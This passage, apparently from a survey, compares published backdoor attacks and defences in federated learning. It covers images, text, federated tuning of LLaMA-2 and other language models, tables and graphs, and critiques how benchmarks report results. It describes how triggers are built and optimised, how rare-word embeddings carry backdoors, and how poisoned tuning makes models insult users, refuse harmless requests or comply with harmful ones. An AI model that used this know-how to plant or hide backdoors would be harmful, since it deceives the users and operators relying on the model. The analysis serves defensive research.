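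Bouchiha and colleagues ran the same Neurotoxin attack with and without a server, using smartphone motion data to classify six activities. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a filter called SPP held the attack success rate (ASR) to between 16% and 21%. The attack may have had almost no effect in these tests, because any test examples that already belonged to the target class could account for about one in six, or 16.7%. Without a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME gave weaker protection, and the ASR under SPP rose to nearly 100%. Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that clients see too few updates to recognise unusual ones, and that their own models gradually become contaminated, which makes poisoned models look normal.

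IBA, which generates a trigger for each image, was the strongest attack in the main tests. It reached an ASR of at least 50% in 40 of 52 combinations of defence, dataset and data split, compared with 18 for A3FL and 11 for Neurotoxin. The table gives IBA's results against six defences, the last three designed for networks without a server.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | Traffic signs, even data | Traffic signs, uneven data |
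|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| FLAME | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSight | 67.7% | 78.2% | 49.7% | 55.4% |
| DFL-Dual | 75.7% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 76.5% |
| UBAR | 72.3% | 80.7% | 4.6% | 40.2% |
| ABALANCE | 90.4% | 91.2% | 8.2% | 37.0% |

On CIFAR-10, IBA got past every defence, even when all clients had similar data. Bouchiha and colleagues conclude that the dataset itself is vulnerable. That fits the earlier finding that optimised triggers can fool an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model, but their measures don't include a test on one. They also write that all defences fail under stealthier attacks on harder tasks, including traffic signs. But in their own table, five of the six defences above held IBA to 10% or less on traffic signs when clients had similar data.

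The attack's success also depends on the shape of the network. On the motion-sensor data without a defence, Neurotoxin's success rate peaked at 65.3% when each of the 50 clients had ten neighbours, and at 97.8% when the clients formed a ring. ABALANCE and UBAR were the only defences that suppressed the backdoor on all six network shapes tested.

### Where the benchmarks agree

Results from both FLPoison and BackFed favour a complete trigger over a split one. In FLPoison, BadNets, which uses a complete trigger, beat DBA, which splits it, in all eight combinations of dataset, data split and training method. FLPoison's version of DBA also enlarges its updates, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger, but the result is in the same direction as BackFed's.

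BackFed and BackDFL both find IBA stronger than the other backdoor attacks in their main comparisons. This agreement is useful because BackDFL comes from a second team, while Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong co-wrote both BackFed and IBA.

FoolsGold also had low accuracy in FLPoison, so its 10.2% clean accuracy in BackFed is less likely to come from a coding mistake found only in BackFed, though both teams could have started from the same faulty code. In FLPoison's data poisoning tests on MNIST, accuracy averaged 49.9% with FoolsGold and 89.6% with plain averaging. The CIFAR-10 runs failed because of unsuitable settings.

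### FLAME and Multi-Krum in two studies

The results for FLAME differ much more. Lian and colleagues tested four defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, in the experiments that compared split and complete triggers. The figures are averages over five seeds, measured at the end of the attack window using DBA's compact layout.

| Defence | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, complete trigger |
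|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

FLTrust accepted nearly two thirds of the malicious updates but still greatly weakened the attack, because it can give an accepted update very little weight. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLAME, FLTrust and Multi-Krum all kept the attack success rate below 3%.

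Lian and colleagues also tried to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 100 clean images. Pruning neurons and retraining on clean images both left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, cut the ASR to between 12% and 58% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. After this repair, the split trigger worked 58.4% of the time when its pieces were in the corners of the image, and the complete trigger worked 35.4% of the time.

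Dao and colleagues also tested a complete trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. With Multi-Krum, the ASR was 12.2%, close to the 9.4% that Lian and colleagues reported, but with FLAME it was 84.2%, compared with Lian and colleagues' 27.7%. Relative to no defence, FLAME lowered the ASR by 59 points in Lian and colleagues' study but raised it by 26 points in Dao and colleagues' study.

The two studies differ in many ways:

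| | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per 100 clients | 10 | 4 |
| Poisoned images per batch of 64 | 20 | 5 |
| Attack window | 300 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Malicious updates sent, on average | 300 | 80 |
| Server learning rate | 0.1 for defences that use one | 1 |
| Trigger | 5 × 5 patch | Four short bars, 24 pixels in total |
| Attackers assumed by Multi-Krum | The true number in each round | Always two |
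| Measure | Mean of the last 30 attack rounds | End of the window, mean of five seeds |
| Implementation | BackFed | Lian and colleagues' own code |

At the reported detection rates, FLAME's filter let through about 265 malicious updates in Dao and colleagues' experiment and about 17 in Lian and colleagues'. Multi-Krum let through about 51 and 4, respectively. The studies' different measures of attack success rate can't explain these differences, because they already exist when the server decides which updates to accept.

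The amount of poisoning might explain the difference, but its effect could go either way. More poisoned images do more damage if an update gets past the defence, but they should also make the update easier to detect. Attackers may be harder to detect when several take part in the same round. With ten attackers per 100 clients, two or more take part in about 26% of rounds, compared with about 5% with four attackers.

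The number of local training passes may also affect the results. In Lian and colleagues' tests, attackers made six passes over their data while honest clients made two, which may have made the malicious updates stand out. In BackDFL's traffic-sign tests, A3FL's ASR against FLAME rose from 10.2% when clients made one local pass to 47.8% when they made ten.

Another possible cause is how batch-normalisation statistics are handled, a problem that broke Lian and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 runs. In BackFed, FLAME caught only 11.5% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, where the network uses batch normalisation, but 69.4% on FEMNIST with LeNet, which normally doesn't use it. BackDFL's ResNet-18 avoids batch normalisation, and there FLAME held Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 to between 14.8% and 23.9%. This pattern would fit a fault in how BackFed's FLAME handles the statistics, but the experiments differ in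 many other ways, so it is only a reason to check for one.

### How to find the cause

No published experiment isolates the cause of FLAME's different results. As a first step that needs no training, researchers could run both implementations of FLAME on all the client updates saved from a few rounds, with the malicious ones marked. If the implementations reject different clients, the code or its clustering settings must explain at least part of the difference in results.

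The next step is to test five differences: the number of attackers, the number of poisoned images, the server's learning rate, the length of the window and the implementation. All runs should use the same starting model, data split, trigger and local training, and report both measures of ASR. For each seed, the server should also select the same clients where possible.

The researchers could start from each study's settings and switch one factor at a time to the other study's value. Starting from both studies matters because the factors may interact. For example, more poisoned images might help the attack only when several attackers appear together. This design has 12 configurations, or 60 runs with five seeds. Running the same attacks without a defence would add 50 runs rather than 60, because the choice of FLAME implementation would no longer be a factor. Testing every combination with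 FLAME would take 160 runs but would show the interactions fully.

If none of the five factors explains the gap, the next candidates would be those held constant, especially local training and the trigger.

### How benchmarks can mislead

A mistake in a popular benchmark's code can affect every paper that uses it, and their results would then agree because they share the mistake. Dao and colleagues chose methods with open-source implementations so that they could check their own versions against them, but they found errors in some of the open-source code.

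Default settings can also become the target. If every paper uses the same number of attackers, patch and batch size, designers may tune a defence until it works there, perhaps without meaning to. BackDFL shows how much one default can matter. These are the ASRs for A3FL on traffic signs with uneven data:

| Batch size | FLAME | ABALANCE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51.3% | 57.6% |
| 32 (default) | 36.4% | 7.4% |
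| 48 | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 10.4% | 10.3% |

ABALANCE did best at the default batch size of 32, where it was far ahead of FLAME. It was slightly behind at 16 and almost level at 64. Bouchiha and colleagues designed ABALANCE themselves, by adding an adaptive threshold to an earlier defence. The pattern doesn't show that they tuned it to the default, and it could be partly chance, but testing only that size would greatly exaggerate ABALANCE's advantage.

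Unequal tuning is harder to detect. Benchmark authors know their own method best and may run the others with settings from the original papers, which may not suit the new data. Dao and colleagues' clustering settings, for example, may partly explain FLAME's poor result. As with comparisons of attacks, every method should get the same amount of tuning, and a benchmark could also report results before and after tuning.

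### The case for benchmarks

Most of these problems also exist without benchmarks, but they are harder to see. Researchers who write their own versions of rival methods can also make mistakes and tune the methods unequally, and fewer people will read their code. When someone finds a bug in a shared framework, one correction can fix all later experiments, and researchers know which earlier papers to recheck.

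Benchmarks also make larger tests practical. Dao and colleagues found that BackFed ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, because BackFed trains several clients at once. This speed makes it easier to add seeds, vary the defaults and run the controls that individual papers often leave out.

The risk of shared bugs is a good reason to keep several independent benchmarks instead of agreeing on one. If everyone had used BackFed's version of FLAME, researchers might have attributed the 84.2% to the defence itself. The figure looks doubtful only because other teams tested FLAME with different code and two of them also published how many malicious updates the filter accepted or caught.

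## Moving attacks from images to text

The conflicting results for FLAME all come from image classifiers, like most of the evidence on backdoors in federated learning. But one of federated learning's main uses is in phone keyboards, which work with text, and researchers now also study how organisations could fine-tune large language models together. An attack on a language model needs a different kind of trigger and often a different definition of success, so two papers can use the same name for attacks that have little in common.

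### What replaces a patch

A pixel-patch trigger works because it can sit in the same place in every image, its pixels can take almost any colour, and covering a few pixels leaves a plane recognisable. In text, sentences vary in length, so a trigger has no fixed position. Words come from a limited list, and adding just one, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a review.

Some attackers use a rare word such as "cf" as the trigger, which keeps the text's meaning but looks odd. Others use a phrase or sentence made of common words, such as "I watched this 3d movie last weekend". In next-word prediction, the trigger can be the context itself, so ordinary users can set off the backdoor by accident. For example, when a user types "Roads in Portugal are", a backdoored model suggests "horrible".

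The attacker can also choose where in the model to store the backdoor. A language model keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, changed only the embeddings of a few rare words and left the rest of the model to ordinary training.

Position still matters in text. Yoo and Kwak's backdoor worked better when they inserted the trigger words near the start of the text and within a narrow range. Unlike an image patch, which can stay the same when the network changes, trigger words also have to suit the way the model splits text into fragments. When Yoo and Kwak switched language models, they had to replace "cf", "mn" and "bb" with "RH", "UI" and "GF".

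### Why pixel optimisation does not carry over

A3FL and IBA improve an image trigger through many small changes. If $g$ is the trigger and $L$ measures how far the model is from giving the target label, each step is

$$g\;\leftarrow\; g-s\,\nabla_g L$$

where $s$ is the step size. The result may contain a pixel value that no image file can store, but rounding moves it by at most half of one of the 255 steps between black and white. The rounded trigger works almost as well.

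The same step on a word changes its embedding, and the new embedding usually doesn't match any word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "film" at (1, 0) and "boat" at (0, 1). If the optimiser moves from "film" to (0.6, 0.5), "film" is still the closest word, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but there are still gaps between words.

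An attacker can still use the gradient to choose which words to try. The estimated effect of replacing word $i$ with word $j$ is

$$L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}\approx(e_j-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are their embeddings. The attacker ranks the candidates by this estimate and tests the best ones. The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change, and the search is large. With 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes one gradient-guided method, GBTL, which learns a single trigger that works across many instructions. It is the nearest relative of an optimised image trigger, but it searches among words instead of adjusting pixels.

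Yoo and Kwak avoid the problem by keeping the word fixed and optimising its embedding, which is part of the model. Their attack therefore works only on a poisoned model, whereas an optimised image trigger can also make an unpoisoned one misclassify inputs.

### What counts as success

In sentiment classification, ASR has the same definition as for images. If the target label is "positive", it is the share of negative tweets containing the trigger that the model labels positive. But with only two labels, ordinary mistakes raise ASR much more. Dao and colleagues began their attack on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, with a model that was 72.7% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly between the labels, about 27% of negative tweets would count as successes without any trigger. The corresponding figure for their CIFAR-10 model was about 3%.

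In next-word prediction, the attack succeeds if the model's top suggestion is the attacker's word. Dao and colleagues added "pasta from Astoria tastes" to the end of Reddit posts and counted how often the model continued with "delicious". Every post ends with the same trigger phrase, so a high ASR does not show that the backdoor works on other sentences about Astoria. An unpoisoned model might also suggest "delicious" occasionally, since it fits the sentence.

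Free text generation has no single measure of success. Yoo and Kwak trained a model to write news headlines and tried to make it produce one false headline about Barack Obama whenever the trigger words appeared. With 3% of clients malicious, the model produced the exact headline for 63% of triggered articles, while ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the target text, was 0.81 out of 1. With 5%, the figures were 85% and 0.98. Reporting only ROUGE would make the 3% attack look closer to complete success than the exact-match rate does.

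Other attackers want a type of answer, such as an insult or a refusal. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested several such goals and measured success with and without the trigger. These are their results for LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, when the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic" and the server used plain averaging:

| Attacker's goal | Without trigger | With trigger |
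|---|---|---|
| Negative or insulting answers | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 51.0% | 73.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 44.0% | 48.0% |

In the last row, the poisoned training seems to have made the model comply with harmful requests in general. This is a serious failure but hardly a backdoor, because the trigger adds only four percentage points. Chen, Xu and colleagues note that the attack aims for a general willingness to answer, which a model can show without a trigger, and that the model's answers also vary by chance. The 51.0% figure for sentiment labels may include reviews that already had the target label.

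### Text experiments from 2018 to 2022

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack on text from the start. On Reddit data, plain data poisoning needed 400 malicious clients to reach the 50% backdoor accuracy that model replacement achieved with eight. They also pointed out that Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger for each label, suits image classifiers with few classes. A word predictor has tens of thousands of possible outputs, and its trigger may be an ordinary sentence.

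Zhang and colleagues tested their Neurotoxin attack on ten tasks, four of which used text. Two used Reddit, one with an LSTM, an older type of language network, and one with GPT-2. The other two used an LSTM to classify the sentiment of tweets and IMDB film reviews. Ten clients took part in each round, and the server clipped their updates. On Reddit with the LSTM, the ordinary backdoor disappeared after 24 rounds, while Neurotoxin's persisted to some degree for more than 170.

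They also reported that Neurotoxin could implant a backdoor triggered by a single word. They said earlier attacks could not do this because honest updates would almost always overwrite the word's embedding. That is plausible for common words, but Yoo and Kwak's attack, published the same year, relies on words that honest clients hardly ever use, so honest updates leave those embeddings almost unchanged.

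Yoo and Kwak tested two classification tasks with DistilBERT, a small transformer language model. One task sorts messages from 20 newsgroups by topic, and the other, SST-2, labels the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. The attacker first trained normally, then adjusted the trigger embeddings until the model gave the target label. A refinement called gradient ensembling also used shared models from earlier rounds, so that the embeddings would keep working as the rest of the model changed.

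The attack needed very few poisoned updates:

| Task | Malicious share | Rounds | Poisoned updates, about | Final backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | 1% | 50 | 5 | 86.9% to 98.4% |
| SST-2 | 0.5% | 100 | 5 | 98.2% to 99.1% |
| SST-2 | 0.1% | 200 | 2 | Above 90% |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the data among clients. Gradient ensembling added 0.9 to 9.7 percentage points. The two lower shares amount to less than one client in 100, so Yoo and Kwak simulated them by including an attacker in training at fixed intervals.

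Clipping barely reduced the final backdoor accuracy unless the limit was tight enough to harm ordinary accuracy. The median worked much better because most clients barely change a rare word's embedding, so the median change is close to zero. The backdoor became noticeably stronger only when about 20% of clients were malicious. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, however, the median did not stop a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch. A patch backdoor can use parameters that honest clients also change, so the poisoned values stand out less.

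Few papers compare the same attack on images and text, but Wen and colleagues do so for the attack that simulates later honest training. The text tasks were next-word prediction for 2,000 Reddit users and sentiment classification for 1,000 Twitter users, both with a three-layer transformer. The table shows average backdoor accuracy after the last attack, with attackers taking part in random rounds.

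| Task | Ordinary attack | Attack that anticipates honest training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The new attack did better on every task, but by only three points on Sentiment140. Because Sentiment140 has two labels, some of the remaining 29.9% could be ordinary error. The attack simulated nine future steps on CIFAR-10, three on Reddit and two on Sentiment140, so the data type is not the only possible reason for the smaller gain.

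### Current benchmark results

Model replacement was the only attack Dao and colleagues tested on text. They used ALBERT, a small transformer, for Sentiment140 and an LSTM for Reddit. In both cases, 10% of clients were malicious and poisoned all their training examples, and the attack lasted 200 rounds. The ASR stayed above 95% during the attack and for another 200 rounds of honest training. On Reddit, it fell by less than one percentage point in the last 50 rounds.

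That persistence is far greater than in the Neurotoxin paper, where the ordinary attack on Reddit fell below 50% after 11 rounds. One likely reason is the amount of poison. With 100 clients per round, Dao and colleagues' server received about 2,000 malicious updates on Reddit, compared with as few as 40 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the server also clipped them. The trigger may matter too. Honest clients have a chance to correct a backdoor when they write about similar things, and Reddit users write about "people in" some country much more often than about pasta from Astoria.

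Dao and colleagues' success with ALBERT also conflicts with Yoo and Kwak's attempt to use model replacement on DistilBERT, which learned neither the main task nor the backdoor. Yoo and Kwak suspected that transformers are too sensitive for simple enlargement, but ALBERT is a transformer as well. Their server offers another possible explanation. It used momentum of 0.9, which means that it repeats 90% of its previous step in the next round. One update then contributes

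$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10$$

times its original size over the following rounds. An attacker who enlarges an update just enough to replace the model under plain averaging could overshoot by up to a factor of ten. Repeating the test without momentum would show whether this caused the failure.

Chen and colleagues, who built TFLlib, tested attacks on a small transformer called TinyBERT, using IMDB reviews and AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. Several attacks kept high success rates on both datasets in the practical setting, and the stronger ones reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Their results outside text were more uneven.

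They could implement DBA, the edge-case attack, model replacement and Neurotoxin for text, but not A3FL or CerP. The settings missing from their paper include the exact triggers. This is a bigger problem for text than for images, because without them "DBA on AG News" could mean several different attacks.

### Same attack or same name

An attack transfers if the part that made it work on images can do the same job on text. Model replacement and Neurotoxin mostly change how the attacker trains or sends updates, so they can transfer with a new trigger. Other names cover larger changes:

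| Name | On images | On text | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Enlarged update | Enlarged update | The method, if the server combines updates in the same way |
| Neurotoxin | Avoids parameters that honest clients change most | The same | The method |
| Edge-case attack | Photographs of Southwest planes labelled "truck" | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative" | The use of rare inputs |
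| DBA | Pieces of one pixel pattern | Different trigger words for different attackers | The division among clients |
| BadNets | A pixel patch | An inserted word | The relabelling of examples with a trigger |
| A3FL and IBA | A trigger computed from pixels | No direct counterpart | Only the general aim |

Yoo and Kwak adapted DBA to text by giving each attacker different trigger words, but the backdoor did not last between attacks. They attribute this to attackers appearing only about every ten rounds, instead of every one or two as in the original DBA work. However, attackers made up 1% of the 100 clients, or one client, so it is unclear how they divided the trigger. The result is therefore weak evidence about splitting triggers in text. Comparing split triggers with complete phrases, using the same number of attackers for each, would be more informative.

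Studies that use the same dataset can still test different backdoors. On Sentiment140, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to label tweets containing "I am African American" as negative, while Dao and colleagues used almost the same sentence with "positive" as the target. One backdoor may be harder to implant than the other if the model already associates the sentence with one label.

### Federated tuning of large language models

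Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests and answers. In the federated version, clients usually keep the original model frozen and train a small set of added parameters with a method called LoRA. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' experiments, each client trained about 17 million parameters added to LLaMA-2's 6.7 billion. Freezing the original model affects which attacks carry over. For example, Yoo and Kwak's attack changes word embeddings, so it cannot work directly if the embeddings stay frozen and the server accepts only the added parameters.

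In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied honest clients who unknowingly train on poisoned public data. They tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions, mostly with ten clients whose data had the same make-up. When 10% of all training examples were poisoned, the ASR was between 92.8% and 99.5%. The ordinary word "Firstly" worked about as well as rare strings such as "cf". This result doesn't contradict the idea that rare triggers last longer, because the poisoned examples stayed in the training data throughout.

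To follow the backdoor during training, they estimated its direction, $v$, from the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients. They then compared the part of the shared update $\Delta$ in that direction with the rest:

$$\mathrm{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_v\,\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta-\mathrm{Proj}_v\,\Delta\rVert^2}$$

This ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples cause little error, so clients that hold them send updates much like other clients' updates. A filter that examines updates may therefore work best early in training. A server could not calculate this ratio, because it would need to know which clients hold poisoned data.

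In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krum and FreqFed, which clusters updates after a frequency analysis, kept the ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. Both defences failed when affected clients became the majority. These results are more specific than the paper's conclusion that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat. They match Krum's behaviour on images, where it also depends on honest updates outnumbering similar malicious ones.

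FreqFed did much worse in Chen, Xu and colleagues' experiments, even though only four of the ten clients were malicious. When the trigger was "BadMagic" and the goal was negative answers, the ASR on LLaMA-2 was 66.0% with FreqFed and 70.7% without a defence. The way the data were divided may be one reason. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster of updates, which honest clients are likely to form when their data are similar. Chen, Xu and colleagues gave clients texts of different lengths, however, and found that honest updates were spread out while malicious ones were alike. The attackers also poisoned half of their data. Testing FreqFed on both kinds of data split with the same attack would help find the cause.

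FLAME performed poorly, as it had in BackFed's image tests. Across five triggers, it removed an average of 19% of malicious updates and 49.5% of honest ones. With four malicious clients and six honest ones, this would raise the malicious share of the remaining updates from 40% to about 52%. RFA also left most of the backdoors in place. Strong noise reduced the ASR to zero but made the model produce nonsense, a more extreme version of the trade-off seen with images.

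The FedGraph defence looks for clients whose updates are unusually alike, much as FoolsGold does. It caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly removed 2.3% of honest ones. According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces ASR to below 10%, but the paper's results include 21% for one attack on LLaMA-2 and 18% for another. The main experiments do not include attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from one another.

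The model trained with plain averaging also scored worse than random guessing on a test of ordinary performance. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word fragment, was about 256,000. Guessing at random would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for LLaMA-2. Either the model was badly damaged or the measurement was wrong, so it is hard to know how well these attacks would work on a model that still writes normally.

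Results also depend on the model. A trigger made of three inserted words produced negative answers 92.0% of the time on LLaMA-2, 36.0% on Qwen2.5 and 33.0% on Mistral. This trigger resembles DBA's assembled pattern, but every attacker trained on all three words, so the experiment does not test splitting a trigger among attackers.

Both studies leave several of the main findings from images untested. All ten clients take part in every round, so the results give little evidence about settings where clients are selected at random from a large population. Neither study reports a period of clean training after the poisoning stops, so it is unknown how long the backdoors last. Neither uses a trigger optimised against the current model.

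Filtering clients' updates also cannot stop a backdoor that does not come from the clients. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that places the backdoor in the base model before federated tuning begins. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the attacker is the server, which uses information leaked from clients' updates to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. A malicious server could switch off any defence it was supposed to run.

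## Moving attacks from images to tables, graphs and time-based data

Banks, hospitals and drug companies are among the most likely users of federated learning, and much of their data consists of records, molecules and measurements. Image triggers rely on conditions that such data often don't meet. Every image in a dataset has the same grid of pixels, and most pixels can change without altering what the image shows. In a table, each column has its own meaning, so changing one value can change the meaning of the record. A graph has no fixed position, such as the top left corner of an image, where an attacker can place a patch.

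| Data | Trigger | Plausible change | What carries over from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Chosen values in a few columns | Values that occur in real rows and fit the other columns | Relabelling, and splitting the trigger by column |
| Graphs | A small pattern of connections | One that leaves the graph valid and its correct label unchanged | Relabelling and splitting, but not a fixed position |
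| Time-based data | A pattern at certain moments | One that the sensor could really record | The patch, with time as an extra dimension |
| Features divided between organisations | A pattern in one organisation's share of the input | One that resembles its usual output | The patch, but not the relabelling |

### Loan records with a disastrous credit history

Xie and colleagues tested DBA on images and on loans from the American lender Lending Club. The model uses 91 features to sort loans into nine statuses, such as "current" and "late". The loans divide naturally among 51 clients, one for each state and the District of Columbia. The paper gives a total of 1,808,534 loans, but its counts for the nine statuses add up to 2,260,668. The smaller figure is 80% of the larger, so it probably covers only the training data.

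The trigger gives a borrower 20 bankruptcies, 100 tax liens, 100 negative public records, 20 accounts in arrears, 80 accounts that were at least 90 days late in the past two years, and 10 that were recently 120 days late. Each of the three attackers sets two of these values and relabels the altered rows as repaid loans that fell outside the lender's credit policy, a status that fewer than one loan in 1,000 has.

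Every trigger value is slightly higher than its column's maximum in the data. No honest row contains any of these values, so training on honest data is unlikely to correct what the model learns about them. The same applies to image triggers with pixels brighter than white. A borrower could have 100 tax liens, but a simple range check would reject the row. The attacker would also need a way to enter the values, and applicants can't usually edit the bankruptcy count that a credit agency supplies.

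The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an ordinary-looking trigger would work. A trigger of two bankruptcies and three tax liens would pass a range check, but honest clients may hold similar rows with correct labels, which would weaken the backdoor.

The choice of columns strongly affected the ASR. Xie and colleagues ranked the columns by how much a simplified version of the unpoisoned model relied on them, then ran DBA with six unimportant columns and with six important ones, such as the outstanding principal. Twenty rounds after the attack, the ASR was 85.72% with the unimportant columns and 0% with the important ones, probably because honest clients keep correcting how the model uses the important columns.

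This resembles the effect of position in an image, where triggers in the middle of a handwritten digit faded faster than triggers near the edge. For a table, the attacker chooses a column instead of a position. The poisoning also raised the importance of the six trigger columns from 1–8 to 89–98 on a scale from 0 to 100. A server could look for such a jump, though the importance of columns can also change during training without poisoning.

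Defences also behaved differently on the loan data. The two attacks' distances from RFA's geometric median differed less than on MNIST, at 0.81 for the single attacker and 0.71 to 0.75 for DBA. Both attacks did poorly against Multi-Krum, which Xie and colleagues attribute to honest clients quickly agreeing because the task is simple.

### Hospital and shopping records

Chen and colleagues used two tabular datasets with only yes-or-no features. Texas100 has 67,330 hospital records with 6,170 features each, including diagnoses, injuries, age and length of stay. Purchase100 has 197,324 shopping records, each showing which of 600 products a person bought. Both datasets have 100 classes.

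A yes-or-no feature can't change slightly, so the natural measure of a trigger's size is the number of features it flips. Flipping only a few can still create an impossible record, such as a patient in two age groups at once.

Preparing the data can also make some flips much stronger than others. If the code standardises each column and 1% of people bought a product, a "yes" in that column becomes

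$$\frac{1-0.01}{\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}}\approx 9.9$$

For a product that half the people bought, a "yes" becomes 1. A trigger made of rare products would therefore send a much stronger signal through the network than one made of common products, even with the same number of flips.

Chen and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network for 500 rounds, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. On Texas100 in their practical setting, the edge-case attack worked at every share of malicious clients, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates. On Purchase100, model replacement mostly failed, and DBA's one high success rate coincided with the collapse in clean accuracy, so it is doubtful evidence of a backdoor. Chen and colleagues' rules forbid the enlarged updates that model replacement depends on, so its weak results don't show that it fails on tables.

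### What makes a table row an edge case

In image data, an edge case can be a recognisable kind of picture, such as the Southwest planes, but the term is less clear for tables. A hospital record might be unusual because it contains a rare diagnosis, or because it combines common values that seldom occur together, such as an age of 20 and a hip replacement.

Texas100 has 6,170 features, so almost every row may be unique and rarity alone isn't a useful test. Researchers could instead measure a row's distance from its nearest neighbours, or estimate its probability with a model of the clean data. These methods can select different rows, and Chen and colleagues do not specify how they chose theirs, so their most effective attack on Texas100 is hard to repeat.

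Unlike DBA's loan trigger, real but unusual rows would pass any check for impossible values. But the attacker could use the backdoor only on people whose records fit. Unusual rows are also the ones an unpoisoned model is most likely to misclassify, so tests of this attack need the same unpoisoned control as tests of an optimised trigger.

### Triggers made of connections

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its description of each node using the node's neighbours, and can then combine these descriptions to classify the whole graph. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) notes that graphs have no coordinates and vary in size, which makes a trigger hard to define.

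Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, used a subgraph as the trigger. They draw a random graph with $s$ nodes, connecting each pair with probability $\rho$. They then choose $s$ random nodes in a training graph, replace the connections among them with those of the trigger, and relabel the graph. The expected number of edges in the trigger is

$$\rho\,\frac{s(s-1)}{2}$$

They set $\rho$ to 0.8 and $s$ to 20% of the average number of nodes. For molecules with 30 atoms on average, the trigger would have six atoms and about 12 bonds, so each atom would bond with four others in the trigger alone. Oxygen normally forms only two bonds, so many of the altered molecules could not exist.

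The trigger can even change a graph's correct label. One of the three datasets, TRIANGLES, consists of artificial graphs labelled by the number of triangles they contain. For graphs of about 20 nodes, the trigger has four nodes and contains two triangles on average. Adding it may therefore move a graph into another class. If that is the target class, a correct prediction would count as a successful attack in the ASR.

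### Distributed attacks on graphs

The other two datasets, NCI1 and PROTEINS_full, contain molecular structures. Xu and colleagues compared DBA with a single attacker who used the complete trigger. Most experiments had five clients, two or three of them malicious in DBA, and every client joined every round. Attackers did not enlarge their updates. Each result is an average of ten runs.

DBA roughly matched or beat the single attacker in almost every case. On NCI1 with a network called GAT, it led by 17.5 points with two attackers and 20.7 with three. However, the single attacker supplied a fifth of the updates, while DBA's attackers supplied two or three fifths, so these experiments have the same confound as the original DBA results.

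The trigger also grew with the number of attackers. Each piece had 20% as many nodes as an average graph, so with two attackers the complete trigger covered up to 40% of a graph, and with three, up to 60%. Xu and colleagues used up to 20 attackers when they simulated 100 clients on TRIANGLES. Twenty separate pieces would have four times as many nodes as an average graph, so the pieces must have overlapped or overwritten one another. The single attacker had to learn this whole trigger from one client's data.

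The table gives the ASR in the 100-client experiment for three types of graph network, with the single attacker first and DBA second:

| Attackers in DBA | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5%, 2.0% | 1.5%, 3.9% | 7.6%, 6.9% |
| 10 | 1.4%, 1.4% | 1.1%, 3.7% | 2.9%, 8.8% |
| 15 | 1.3%, 1.1% | 1.2%, 7.0% | 2.9%, 10.9% |
| 20 | 1.5%, 2.0% | 1.5%, 8.0% | 5.5%, 20.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DBA is still effective when 20% of clients are malicious, but their evidence is an ASR of 20.5% on one network. The ASR on the other two networks stayed at 8% or below.

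In another test, the attack was no stronger when all of DBA's attackers used the same piece of the trigger than when they used different pieces. This comparison equalises the number of attackers but still doesn't test the complete trigger, so it remains unclear whether splitting a trigger helps on graphs.

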